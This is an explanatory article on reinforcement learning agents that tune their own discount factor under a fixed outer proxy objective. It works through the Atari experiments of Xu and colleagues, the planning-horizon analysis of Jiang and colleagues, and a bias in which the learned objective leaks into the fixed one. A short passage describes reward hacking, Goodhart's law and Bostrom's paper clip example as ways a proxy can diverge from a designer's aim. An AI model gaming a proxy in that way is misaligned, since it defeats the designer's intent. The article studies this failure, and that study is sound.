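# Agents that learn their own objective: drift from the designer's aim, and the fixed proxy meant to prevent it

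## The learned objective, the fixed objective and the designer's aim

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a person typing questions. Usually a designer writes the objective before training starts and does not change it afterwards.

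Some agents also adjust their objective as they learn. The adjustable part may be a single number or, as *POMRL* (2022) notes, the whole objective function. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, built Atari-playing agents that tuned their own objective, guided by a second objective with fixed settings. Such an agent could end up pursuing something its designer never wanted. How well a fixed objective prevents this depends on details of how the agent learns.

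### Reward, return and value

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reward, which is one number: r = R(s, a). Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. A good policy has to earn reward over time, so training aims at the return, a total of future rewards that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action. The number γ (gamma) is the discount factor and lies between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1 every reward counts in full. As a rule of thumb, an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Beyond that distance rewards fade fast: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a thousand steps from now is worth about 0.00004. Murphy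 gives the discount two jobs. It keeps the total finite when the task never ends, and it favours policies that reach their goal sooner.

The value function gives the return to expect, on average, from a given state under the present policy:

V(s) = E[G | s]

The agent does not know this function and has to learn an estimate of it, often called the critic. One way to learn it is to play to the end, add up the rewards and compare the total with the estimate. Most agents use a quicker way called bootstrapping, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as updating value estimates from other learned estimates instead of waiting for complete returns. After one step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent makes the correction

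V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a small step size. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. Of the better informed one, only r came from the environment. The rest is the critic's own estimate for the next state, and if that estimate is wrong, the error spreads to V(s). So a bootstrapped return is partly a measurement and partly a guess, which matters a good deal once somebody wants to use a return as a judge.

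### Why let the objective change at all

Setting the discount factor γ close to 1 often produces a worse agent, even when the designer judges it by long-run reward. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) reports training a standard algorithm with γ at 0.99, 0.9975 and 1 on three tasks lasting up to 2,000 steps, where the goal was to maximize total undiscounted reward. Lower values of γ improved the final undiscounted score on all three tasks. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), training on a task of finite length broke down once γ went above 0.99.

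*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) offers overfitting as an explanation. It distinguishes the evaluation discount, which is fixed by the problem, from the guidance discount γ, which the planning algorithm can set freely. The planner uses a model of the environment estimated from limited data. The paper proves that γ controls how many policies could be optimal when the rewards are fixed but the environment's dynamics can vary. At γ = 0 only one policy can be optimal (if each state has a single best immediate reward), and as γ approaches 1 nearly every policy can be. Having more policies to choose from gives the planner more chances to overfit by picking one that merely suits the accidents of a small data set.

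Their bound on the resulting loss has two terms. One is the price of short sight,

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × R_max

where R_max is the largest possible reward. It falls to zero as the guidance discount γ rises to the evaluation discount γ_eval. The other is the price of trusting an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate. The best setting therefore tends to lie somewhere below γ_eval and to creep upwards with more data. Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with γ_eval = 0.99. The best guidance discount was on average well below 0.99 at every data size they tried, and it rose with the amount of data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, later showed that for several bootstrapping methods a lower discount is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty term of the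 kind statisticians use against overfitting.

The difficulty of long horizons seems to come from the algorithms that people can run in practice, rather than from the horizon itself. Wang, Du and Yang (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that in problems small enough to write out as a table, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the horizon. But their algorithm evaluates every policy in a class, which is infeasible for a large neural network.

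If the most useful γ depends on how much the agent has already seen, no constant γ will be right throughout training. The most useful γ also depends on the task. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small grid worlds and scored them on total reward. The best γ was about 0.94 or 0.97 for gathering 40 scattered items, depending on how widely the items were spread, and about 0.992 for a task with a large prize that vanished after a time limit. Designers can search for such values by hand for each task, but letting the agent find them takes less work and also allows γ to change as learning proceeds.

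### Three objectives

Once γ can move, the word "objective" covers three different things.

The inner objective is the learned one that trains the agent's behaviour. Its adjustable settings are the meta-parameters, written η (eta). In the simplest case, η is just the discount factor γ.

The outer objective, which papers call the meta-objective, is the standard for evaluating changes to the inner objective. The designer fixes the outer objective's settings, written η′, or γ′ when the only setting is a discount factor.

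The true objective is what the designer wants, and it may not be written down anywhere. The outer objective is a measurable proxy for it.

In the method of Xu and colleagues the agent first updates its parameters on one stretch of experience, using the return that η defines. The algorithm then scores the updated agent on another stretch, using the return that η′ defines. Finally it works out how that score would have differed if η had been slightly different, and moves η in the direction that raises the score. In symbols, with θ′ for the updated parameters and J′ for the outer score,

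∂J′/∂η = (∂J′/∂θ′)(dθ′/dη)

This formula does not include the true objective. It uses the fixed settings in its place, "ideally representing a good proxy to the true objective", but the algorithm cannot check whether they are a good proxy.

Whether such a proxy could fully express the designer's aim depends on the designer's preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, and separately considers the common case where the preferences belong to a designer who may observe things the agent does not. It proves that a reward and a discount can express such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns delay.

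This result implies that the discount is part of the goal. If a designer does not mind which of two histories is delayed by a step, even when one is much better than the other, that designer's discount is 1. A γ′ of 0.99 is then already an approximation, whatever its merits for training. Other aims cannot be expressed exactly as a single discounted return. For example, "Earn as much as possible, provided that average harm stays under a limit" can violate two of the five axioms. A designer with that aim may find a serviceable proxy, but an exact translation may not exist.

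### Two questions inside the word "drift"

Suppose an agent faces one decision. Choice A gives a reward of 1 now, and choice B gives a reward of 2 after five steps. With discount γ, the return is 1 for A and 2γ⁵ for B. The two are equal when γ⁵ = ½, or γ ≈ 0.871. An agent that maximises its return takes B when γ is above that value and A when it is below.

| γ | Worth of A | Worth of B | Choice |
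|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.66 | A |
| 0.871 | 1 | 1.00 | tie |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.18 | B |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.90 | B |
| 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 | B |

Suppose the designer wants the larger total, so that B is the right choice. The drift that matters is a change in the learned objective that makes behaviour worse. Behaviour can get worse by the fixed proxy but not by the true objective, or the reverse.

The learned objective can depart from the fixed proxy. Suppose the designer sets γ′ = 0.99 and the learned γ falls to 0.8. The agent now takes A, which scores 1 under the proxy, when B would have scored 1.90. The algorithm can reduce this loss by raising γ, provided that the agent still tries B now and then and the outer score reaches far enough ahead to include the payoff. A difference between γ and γ′ is harmless if it doesn't change the agent's choice. With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, the agent still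 takes B, which the proxy also scores higher, and may well have learned to do so faster than it would have with γ = 0.99.

The fixed proxy can also depart from the true objective. Suppose the designer sets γ′ = 0.8, perhaps because that value trained well in an earlier trial. B is then worth 0.66 under the proxy, less than A. The learned objective can match this proxy perfectly, showing no drift by that standard, and the designer will still get 1 instead of 2 every time. If γ rose by chance to 0.95 and the agent began to take B, the outer objective would record a loss and training would lower γ again, undoing a change that helped the designer.

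The proxy can also fail without anyone choosing a bad number. A score may track the designer's aim for everything a less capable agent does, then fail to track it for a more capable one, a pattern called Goodhart's law. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in ways that fail the true objective. Murphy illustrates it with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because its designer left out the constraints. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy score still rises while the true objective falls.

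### Held-out data and a held-out objective

Xu and colleagues score each update with fixed settings, on experience that the update did not use. The held-out experience and the held-out objective guard against different errors, and in the setting of Jiang and colleagues, either precaution can be removed without the other.

One experiment kept the fixed objective but used no held-out data. Each policy was scored at the fixed discount of 0.99, on the same estimated model that had produced it. The score improved steadily as the guidance discount rose, so selecting by score would always have led to the highest discount available. In the real environment, performance improved only up to a point and then got worse. The objective was correct, but using the same data to find a policy and to grade it caused the error.

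If each candidate γ were graded by its own return on held-out data, and rewards were never negative, the highest γ would win however the agent behaved. Raising γ raises the value of any policy because later rewards count for more. For example, a policy that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. With penalties instead of rewards, the same grading rule would drive γ towards zero.

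To choose a discount in practice, Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned on two of them with each candidate γ, and scored the resulting policy on the third at γ = 0.99. This came close to the best fixed discount at every data size. They warn that a small test set can make short-sighted policies look better than they are, because a model built from few samples looks less random than the real environment.

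Their 0.99 was correct by definition, because the problem statement made it the ultimate measure of performance. A designer outside a benchmark has no guarantee that the chosen value matches their aim. In the two-choice example with γ′ = 0.8, a million held-out trials would show very precisely that A scores higher, but not whether A is what the designer wants.

### Four questions to ask of any such agent

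The agent of Samiei and colleagues can serve as a trial run, since it is small enough to answer all four.

1. What does the agent learn? This one keeps several value estimates, each with its own discount, and learns how heavily to weight each of them in each state.
2. What does the designer hold fixed? The rewards, and a training target for the weights that uses γ = 1.
3. Who or what can affect the fixed part? The discount in the target never moves. But the target is bootstrapped, so it contains the agent's own combined estimate for the next state, and that estimate changes with the weights under judgement.
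4. How does anyone measure the true objective? Here by total reward per episode, with 40 points available in each of three tasks. The agent earned between 36 and 40. On the third task, half of the ten runs favoured discounts that do worse on their own, and the agent still reached the main prize in every run.

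## Atari agents that learned their own discount factor

Xu and colleagues trained agents on 57 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. While an agent learned to play, it also changed one or two numbers in its own objective, and the rest of the objective stayed as the designers had set it. Because so little could change, a reader can follow each change in the objective from its cause to its effect on play.

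The two numbers were the discount factor γ and a bootstrapping setting λ (lambda). The setting λ controls how soon the return stops counting real rewards and falls back on the critic:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁]

With λ = 0, the agent counts one real reward and uses the critic's estimate for everything after it. With λ = 1, it counts every reward in the recorded stretch of play and uses the critic's estimate only for rewards after that stretch.

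### Sutton's check on the next example

The idea for deciding which way to move these numbers goes back to *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (Sutton, 1992). Sutton worked with a linear learner, which predicts by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Each input had its own learning rate, which sets how far its weight moves after an error, and the algorithm adjusted these rates as examples came in. On certain tasks whose right answer kept changing, the algorithm did better than the standard method and found the best possible rates.

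Sutton interpreted the algorithm as an incremental form of hold-one-out cross-validation, in which a statistician fits a model without one data point and then tests it on that point. In a stream of data, each update can be tested on the next example because the learner has not yet trained on it. Xu and colleagues call this online cross-validation, and they applied it to returns instead of learning rates.

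Sutton's examples included the right answer, so an error on the next example was an error against the truth. A reinforcement learning agent isn't given the true value of a state, so Xu and colleagues had to choose a return before they could test an update on later experience, and that choice is η′.

### How one update moves γ

Write θ for the weights of the agent's neural network, which produces both the policy and the critic's estimates. The agent takes a stretch of experience τ, made up of states, actions and rewards, and updates the weights:

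θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

In the Atari runs a stretch was 20 steps long and an update used 32 of them. The update f makes an action more likely if the return that followed it, g_η, was higher than the critic's estimate v, and less likely if it was lower. It also moves the critic's estimate towards g_η. A further term keeps the policy somewhat random, so that the agent goes on trying different actions, but this term does not depend on η. Without it,

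f = α(g_η − v)[∂log π/∂θ + b ∂v/∂θ]

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the action, α is the step size and b is a constant. The settings η enter only through the return, so a small change in η alters the update by

∂f/∂η = α(∂g_η/∂η)[∂log π/∂θ + b ∂v/∂θ]

The algorithm then scores the new weights θ′ on another stretch of experience, τ′, with the fixed settings η′. The direction that would improve this score is

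∂J′/∂θ′ = (g_η′ − v) ∂log π/∂θ′

This expression has no term for the critic's accuracy, because Xu and colleagues wanted the return that leads to the best play, which may not be the easiest to predict. The critic still appears in the expression, as v and inside the bootstrapped return g_η′, so its errors can affect the score.

The chain rule multiplies this direction by dθ′/dη, the effect of η on the new weights. That effect takes some work to compute, since η influences θ′ both through the latest update and through the old weights, which earlier updates had already shaped:

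dθ′/dη = (I + ∂f/∂θ)(dθ/dη) + ∂f/∂η

Here I is the identity matrix. The expensive part is ∂f/∂θ, a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network. For a million weights it has a trillion entries. Xu and colleagues replaced the exact quantity with a running approximation called a trace, z:

z′ = μz + ∂f/∂η

The number μ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the influence of earlier updates fades. In the Atari runs μ was 0, so the trace was just ∂f/∂η, and γ was adjusted based only on its effect on a single update.

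Last, the algorithm changes η:

Δη = +β(∂J′/∂θ′)z′

where β is another step size. The sign needs a comment, because the paper's equations do not match as printed. The paper puts a minus sign in this formula, which is right when J′ is an error that training should reduce. But for game playing it gives, as the gradient of J′, the direction in which the return increases. Taken literally, the two together would move η towards worse play. The paper's formula for the inner objective treats J as a loss, so the likeliest explanation is a minus sign missing from the formula for the outer one. The convention here is that J′ is a score and that training raises it.

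Setting μ to 0 leaves out the later effects of changing η. For example, if a higher γ would lead the agent, after thousands of updates, into a part of the game it had never reached, that benefit would not affect how γ is adjusted now. *Meta-Policy Gradients*, a survey of methods of this kind, notes that looking only a few updates ahead biases the estimate of how η affects learning, while looking many updates ahead can make the estimate noisy and takes more memory.

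### What γ′ does to γ

With μ = 0, and with γ as the only learned setting, substituting the pieces into one another gives a fairly readable rule. For one step of training experience and one step of later experience, it is

Δγ = αβ × (∂g_γ/∂γ) × (g_γ′ − v) × K

The factor ∂g_γ/∂γ comes from the training step and measures how much that step's return would grow if γ were higher. The factor (g_γ′ − v) comes from the later step and is positive if the action taken there turned out better than the critic expected, with the return computed at the fixed discount. K measures how much the training step's weight update also raises the probability of the later action.

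The learned discount γ goes up if a higher value would have strengthened an action that later proved good under the fixed discount γ′, and down if it would have strengthened one that proved bad. The rule contains no term for the distance between γ and γ′, so the fixed discount affects the learned one only through behaviour.

Xu and colleagues use a small prediction task with no decisions to show that a learned discount factor can usefully differ a lot from the fixed one in the outer objective. The learner passes through a chain of ten steps, where rewards alternate between a steady +0.1 and pure noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The outer objective is the squared error in predicting later experience, with γ′ = 1 and λ′ = 1, so it uses the plain total of the remaining rewards. The algorithm can set a separate γ for each state. Over ten runs, it learned a high γ in the states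 that lead to the steady reward and a low γ, far from the fixed value of 1, in the half that lead to noise. A low γ in those states cuts the return short before more noise accumulates.

A similar chain tested λ, with each random reward followed one step later by its negative. The algorithm learned to rely on the critic's estimate in states where the expected remaining reward was zero, and on the reward that actually followed in states where it depended on a previous reward that the current state did not reveal.

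The design of both chains also made γ′ = 1 the right answer. Xu and colleagues mention in a footnote that an outer discount could have a longer horizon than the original problem, perhaps spanning many episodes.

### Why the check uses other experience

The rule for Δγ also shows why the check should not use the data that produced the update. Suppose all rewards are noise with a mean of zero and the critic correctly predicts 0. No discount is better than any other, so on average γ should not change.

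If the update is checked on the same stretch that produced it, γ climbs even when there is nothing to learn. A lucky reward k steps ahead raises ∂g_γ/∂γ by kγᵏ⁻¹ times its size and g_γ′ by γ′ᵏ times its size, while an unlucky reward lowers both. The product of the two changes is positive in either case, and the policy's part of K is also positive because the training action and the test action are the same. If the check uses a separate stretch, the luck in the two stretches is unrelated and the product averages out to zero. Xu and colleagues criticized a method that Zheng and colleagues developed at the same time for learning an extra reward, because it used the same samples for the update and the check.

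Collecting fresh data for every check would be wasteful, so Xu and colleagues used each stretch of data twice. The algorithm updates θ on τ and checks the result on τ′, then updates θ on τ′ and checks the result on τ. *Meta-Policy Gradients* describes a slightly different method, in which the stretch used to check one update becomes the training data for the next. Both methods check each update on data that was not used to make it.

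The experience used in each check is therefore held out only for that check. By the end of the run, every stretch has helped both to train the weights and to choose γ, which leaves no experience for a final test of the learned discount. The stretches may also not be independent of each other. The preprint calls τ′ an independent sample, but the published version drops the word "independent" and gives the time step immediately after τ as an example of τ′. Two neighbouring moments in one game of Pong have a lot in common and are partly shaped by the same luck.

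The later experience used in the check comes from a recent version of the agent, not the updated one. In the framework that Xu and colleagues built on, 80 copies of the agent played the games with slightly outdated weights and sent their experience to a central learner, which corrected for the difference between the old policy and the current one. If no version has ever reached a certain prize, that experience does not include it, so the prize cannot raise the outer score of a discount that would make it worth pursuing.

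γ′ was fixed, so neither the agent nor the algorithm could change it. But the agent produced all the experience to which the algorithm applied γ′, and the agent's critic estimated whatever that experience left out.

### The two-choice example, with γ free to move

An agent facing the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now (A) and a reward of 2 after five steps (B) starts with γ = 0.8 and an equal chance of choosing either. The inner update makes A more likely, but the outer objective is higher for B, which is worth 1.902 at γ′ = 0.99.

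A small example shows the two working against each other. The policy has a single weight θ and picks B with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ). The calculation uses average returns, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, and the algorithm adjusts γ directly. The first round goes as follows.

1. The inner update changes θ by p(1 − p)(2γ⁵ − 1) = −0.086. The probability of B drops from 0.500 to 0.478.
2. The algorithm works out what a higher γ would have done to the new weight. The answer is p(1 − p) × 10γ⁴ = 1.02 for each unit of γ.
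3. It works out what a higher weight would do to the outer score. The answer, at the new p, is p(1 − p)(1.902 − 1) = 0.225 for each unit of θ.
4. The product is 0.23. Multiplied by β, it moves γ from 0.800 to 0.823.

| Round | γ used in the update | Probability of B afterwards | New γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.478 | 0.823 |
| 2 | 0.823 | 0.463 | 0.849 |
| 3 | 0.849 | 0.456 | 0.878 |
| 4 | 0.878 | 0.458 | 0.911 |

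The agent gets worse at its task for three rounds because γ is still below the tie at 0.871. In the fourth round, γ is above that value and the probability of B starts to recover. The agent began with the wrong objective, as measured by the fixed proxy, and the outer objective corrected it.

The repair depends on the agent still trying B. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice in the product, once for the inner update and once for the outer score. If the agent had already settled on A and tried B only one time in a hundred, the first change to γ would be more than 600 times smaller. This is one reason the term that keeps the policy random matters here, even though it does not involve η.

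Suppose B instead gives 100 points after 1,000 steps, which is roughly a minute of play for an Atari agent of this kind, since it makes one decision every four frames. A designer who wants points would certainly take B. At γ′ = 0.99, however, B is worth 0.004 and A is still worth 1. The outer score now improves whenever the agent moves towards A, so the fixed proxy favours the wrong choice, as a γ′ of 0.8 did when B was five steps away.

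Setting γ′ to 0.995 does not help, because B is then worth 0.67. The two options tie at about 0.9954. A designer could easily regard 0.995 and 0.996 as the same setting, but here they lead to opposite behaviour.

### A critic that lags behind

Changing γ during training can also make the critic inaccurate, even though the game stays the same. A critic trained at γ = 0 learns to predict only the next reward. If γ then rises to 1, it should predict the sum of all future rewards, so its estimates are suddenly far off. The policy may likewise have specialised in a return that no longer applies.

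Xu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the network the current value of η as an extra input, encoded as 16 numbers, so that it could learn values and policies for a range of discounts and respond as soon as γ changed. In the published version, they also blocked the gradient through this input. The updates to γ therefore accounted for its effect on what the agent trained on, but not for any effect that changing the input might have on the network.

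They tested this design by removing the extra input while still letting γ adapt, with γ′ = 0.995. The median score fell from 267.9% of the human level with the full method to 183%, below the 211.9% reached by an agent with γ fixed at 0.995. Changing the objective without this safeguard therefore did worse than never changing it, which is drift as measured by the game score, even though each change was evaluated with a sensible fixed proxy. A likely reason is that each check covered the effect of one update, while the harm from a critic that is always out of date builds up over many.

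### Results on 57 games

The baseline was *IMPALA* (2018), a system that trains one network from many copies of an agent playing in parallel. Xu and colleagues trained a separate agent on each game for 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at the console's normal speed. This took about four hours on their hardware. They tuned the new settings, such as β, on six of the 57 games and used the same values for all of them. They also stored γ in a form that keeps it between 0 and 1. Adapting γ slowed training from about 20,000 environment steps a second to about 13,000.

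The scores are human-normalised, so 0% is the level of random play and 100% is the level of a human player. The reported figure is the median over the 57 games. Evaluation games began in one of two ways. With "no-op starts", the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before playing, as in training. With "human starts", the agent takes over from a position in a human's game.

| What the agent learned | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
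|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ only | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ only | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Each column heading gives a fixed discount. The agent trained on this discount in the top two rows. In the bottom two, the discount is γ′, and the agent could train on a different one.

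Learning the discount factor γ raised the median in every column. The paper reports an overall gain of 30% to 80%. These figures are percentage points and match the results for the agents that learned both settings. Relative to the baseline, these gains are about 12% to 53%.

Learning λ alone did not reliably help. It lowered the median score at both discounts with no-op starts, by 6 points and by 11, and raised it with human starts, by 12 points and by 2. The table gives single medians with no measure of spread, so differences of this size may be chance. There was probably little to gain anyway, since setting λ by hand had not made a significant difference either. Still, an agent can adjust its objective under a fixed proxy for 200 million frames and score no better, or slightly worse. Xu and colleagues report game scores but not returns under η′, so we can't tell whether the learned λ also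 did poorly by the proxy, or did well by it and still lost points in the game.

Agents that learned both γ and λ scored higher than agents that learned only γ when γ′ was 0.995, but lower when γ′ was 0.99, by as much as 38 points with no-op starts. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) later let an agent learn its whole objective.

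The agent was the best at the time, with medians of 292.9% and 287.6%, compared with 153% and 223% for Rainbow, the previous record holder. Learning the objective accounted for only part of this improvement. The baseline with γ = 0.995 already beat Rainbow, perhaps partly because of its deeper network. With human starts, changing the baseline's discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 raised the median by 67 points, and letting the agent learn γ and λ raised it by a further 81.

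### Who tuned γ′?

Xu and colleagues chose the value of γ′ themselves. Before the main experiment, they trained the baseline with four fixed discounts to find a value that would be "a good proxy to the true return". The table shows the results alongside the example of 100 points after 1,000 steps.

| Fixed discount | Worth of 100 points after 1,000 steps | Median, human starts | Median, no-op starts |
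|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 144.4% | 191.8% |
| 0.995 | 0.67 | 211.9% | 257.1% |
| 0.998 | 13.5 | 208.5% | 210.7% |
| 0.999 | 36.8 | 114.9% | 153.0% |

Of the values tried, 0.995 worked best for the discount used to evaluate the training. The method still required hand-tuning, but of this discount rather than the one used to train the agent.

The choice of γ′ mattered more for some agents than for others. Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.995 improved the baseline's score by between 65 and 68 points. The same change in γ′ improved the score of agents that learned both γ and λ by 71 points with human starts and 45 with no-op starts. Agents that learned only γ gained 35 points with human starts and lost 5 with no-op starts, so they depended on the designer's number much less than the baseline did. With γ′ at 0.99, they beat the best hand-tuned baseline under both kinds of start, which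 shows that 0.99 was usable for judging even though it was a poor discount for training.

That result exposes a weakness in the search, which ranked discounts by how well an agent trains on them rather than by how well they represent the designer's aim. If the aim is the final score, the discount that represents it is 1. The agents with γ = 0.999 did badly because they had to train on such a long horizon, whereas an agent with a separate inner objective can train on a shorter one.

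The main experiment tried only 0.99 and 0.995 as γ′, so it doesn't show whether 0.998 or 0.999 would have worked better. A longer horizon would represent the score more faithfully, but it would also make the outer return noisier, more dependent on the critic, or both. *Meta-Policy Gradients* reports that a high outer discount seemed to work better in later Atari work by Zahavy and colleagues, who let an agent tune many more of its settings.

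The search gave the designer's aim one way to influence the system. The algorithm never used the game score to adjust γ, but the researchers looked at game scores when they picked γ′, using the same 57 games that they later reported on. This probably inflated the method's results very little, because there were only four candidates and the baseline was given the same discounts. But the researchers' reading of the scores was the only check on whether the proxy was any good, and it took place before the agents began to adapt.

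### Returns and game scores

No value of γ′ could have closed the whole gap between the outer return and the score. *IMPALA* clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 instead of training on the points that the games award, and it treated the loss of a life as the end of the episode. Xu and colleagues wrote that they kept all of its settings. Their list of the important ones leaves out clipping, but their agents very likely trained on clipped rewards too.

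| Quantity | Discount | Size of a reward | After a lost life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned return | γ, which moves | clipped | nothing counts |
| Return under γ′ | 0.99 or 0.995 | clipped | nothing counts |
| Game score | none | full points | play continues |

Suppose an agent has time to hit either ten small targets worth 10 points each or two large ones worth 200 each. The large targets give 400 points in total and the small ones 100. After clipping, every hit counts as 1, so the small targets are worth 10 in total and the large ones 2. An agent trained on clipped rewards learns to score often, which doesn't always earn the most points. The learned return and the outer return both use clipped rewards, so both would be higher for the small targets even though they earn fewer points. This would be true at γ′ = 0.99 and at γ′ = 1, on both training and held-out experience.

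The rule about lives has a similar effect. In some positions, a good player gives up a life to collect more points over the rest of the game. In training, points scored after a lost life don't count, so neither return includes the gains that would justify the sacrifice.

Designers accept such distortions because clipping keeps rewards on a similar scale from game to game, which lets them use one set of settings for all 57. The high medians suggest that an agent that earns more clipped reward usually scores more points too. But a median shows little about the lowest-scoring games. After 200 million frames, the strongest version of *IMPALA* scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture, Freeway and Enduro, and its median over the 57 games would have been the same if it had played those four at half the human level. Adapting γ helps little in such a game at first. If the agent has never earned a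 reward and its critic predicts none, the return is 0 at every discount, so it gives the algorithm no basis for raising or lowering γ.

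## When the learned objective leaks into the fixed one

The Atari agents' outer return used a fixed discount γ′, but it included at most 20 steps of real rewards and relied on the agent's own critic to estimate the rest. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, pointed out that the critic in such agents learns its estimates under the learned discount γ. Changing γ therefore also changes the score the algorithm uses to judge γ.

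### One return with two discounts

Take a return that counts one real reward, r, and uses the critic for everything from the next state s′ onwards. Write V^γ for the value function at the learned discount and V^γ′ for the value function at the fixed one. The outer return should be

r + γ′V^γ′(s′)

but the agents compute

r + γ′V^γ(s′)

The second formula applies γ′ to the first step and γ to all later ones. A reward k steps away should have a weight of γ′ᵏ, but it gets γ′γᵏ⁻¹. The learned discount γ is usually lower than γ′, so the outer score gives too little weight to later rewards and penalties.

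Even a critic that predicted the return under γ perfectly would give the wrong value, because the outer objective needs the return under γ′.

In the two-choice example (1 now for A, 2 after five steps for B), the correct outer value of B at γ′ = 0.99 is 1.90. If the learned γ is 0.8, the biased formula gives 0.99 × 2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.81, which is less than A's 1. The biased values of A and B are equal at γ ≈ 0.843, and below that the check rewards a move towards A and so pushes γ down.

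The table repeats the earlier calculation, starting from γ = 0.8 and an even chance of either choice, with a critic that always exactly predicts the return under the current γ.

| Round | γ, correct check | Probability of B | γ, biased check | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.478 | 0.795 | 0.478 |
| 2 | 0.849 | 0.463 | 0.790 | 0.456 |
| 3 | 0.878 | 0.456 | 0.785 | 0.432 |
| 4 | 0.911 | 0.458 | 0.779 | 0.408 |

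With the biased check, the agent is still getting worse in the fourth round. The error reinforces itself because the biased value of B falls as γ falls, from 0.81 in the first round to 0.75 in the fourth. This is drift as measured by the designer's own fixed proxy, but every step is an improvement according to the outer score as the algorithm computes it. If γ had started at 0.85, the biased check would have raised it.

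Counting more real rewards before relying on the critic weakens the leak. At γ = 0.8, two real rewards bring B's outer value to just over 1, and three bring it to 1.24. The 20-step stretches of Xu and colleagues would cover the whole example, at least when the choice came early in a stretch.

The 20 real rewards in the outer return would not include the prize of 100 points after 1,000 steps, so its value would have to come from the critic. Suppose a designer raises γ′ to 0.998, which makes that prize worth 13.5 now, compared with 1 for the immediate reward. If the critic has learned at γ = 0.99, the prize adds only about 0.005 to the outer return. The designer's choice of γ′ then has almost no effect on how much distant rewards count in the check.

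### Two experiments

Bonnet and colleagues first used the Discounting Chain, a small test problem in which the agent's performance depends on the long-term effect of its first action. They set γ′ to 1, started γ at 0.95 and kept it between 0.9 and 1. They replaced the trained critic with the problem's true value function, which is known, so the wrong discount was the only error in the outer return. They also used one-step returns, which maximize the leak's effect on the outer objective.

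Over ten runs, the standard agents failed to raise γ and settled on the short-sighted policy. The agents that used the value function for γ′ in their outer return did raise γ, and they found the best policy.

The same thing happened with a second type of agent, based on *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021). That method runs the learner several updates ahead, then adjusts η so that the agent reaches the resulting policy sooner. This is meant to make the adjustment less short-sighted, but the last of those updates follows the outer objective, and the learned objective leaks in through that update.

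The other experiment used the game Snake on a 6 × 6 grid. The snake has to eat apples without running into its own body, which takes planning. Here γ started at 0.8, γ′ was again 1, and the agents had to learn their critics. Both the standard agent and the corrected one reached the maximum return, again over ten runs, but the corrected agent raised γ faster and learned sooner. The leak therefore only slowed learning, and one likely reason is that the outer return included up to five real rewards before it used the critic.

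Bonnet and colleagues chose the low starting values to bring out the effect, and they write that both values were too low for a fully trained policy to be optimal. The experiments show that the leak can ruin training, but they are poor evidence about how often it does.

Results from Atari suggest that an agent can do well despite this leak. In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020) let an agent tune many more of its own settings and reached a median score of 364% of human level over 57 games. Their pseudo-code uses the same critic for the inner and outer objectives. But γ started at 0.99 with γ′ at 0.995, and the main policy's discount ended at 0.995, where the biased and correct formulas agree. Their outer objective also included the critic's prediction error under γ′, which may have helped move γ towards γ′. The other starting values they tested for γ were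 between 0.99 and 0.999, so starting values as low as those in the Discounting Chain and Snake remain untested on Atari.

### A second critic

To fix this, Bonnet and colleagues gave the outer objective its own critic by adding a second output, or head, to the critic network and training it to predict the return under γ′. For each step of experience, training reduces the squared gap between the new head's estimate, V_outer(s), and r + γ′V_outer(s′), neither of which contains the learned γ.

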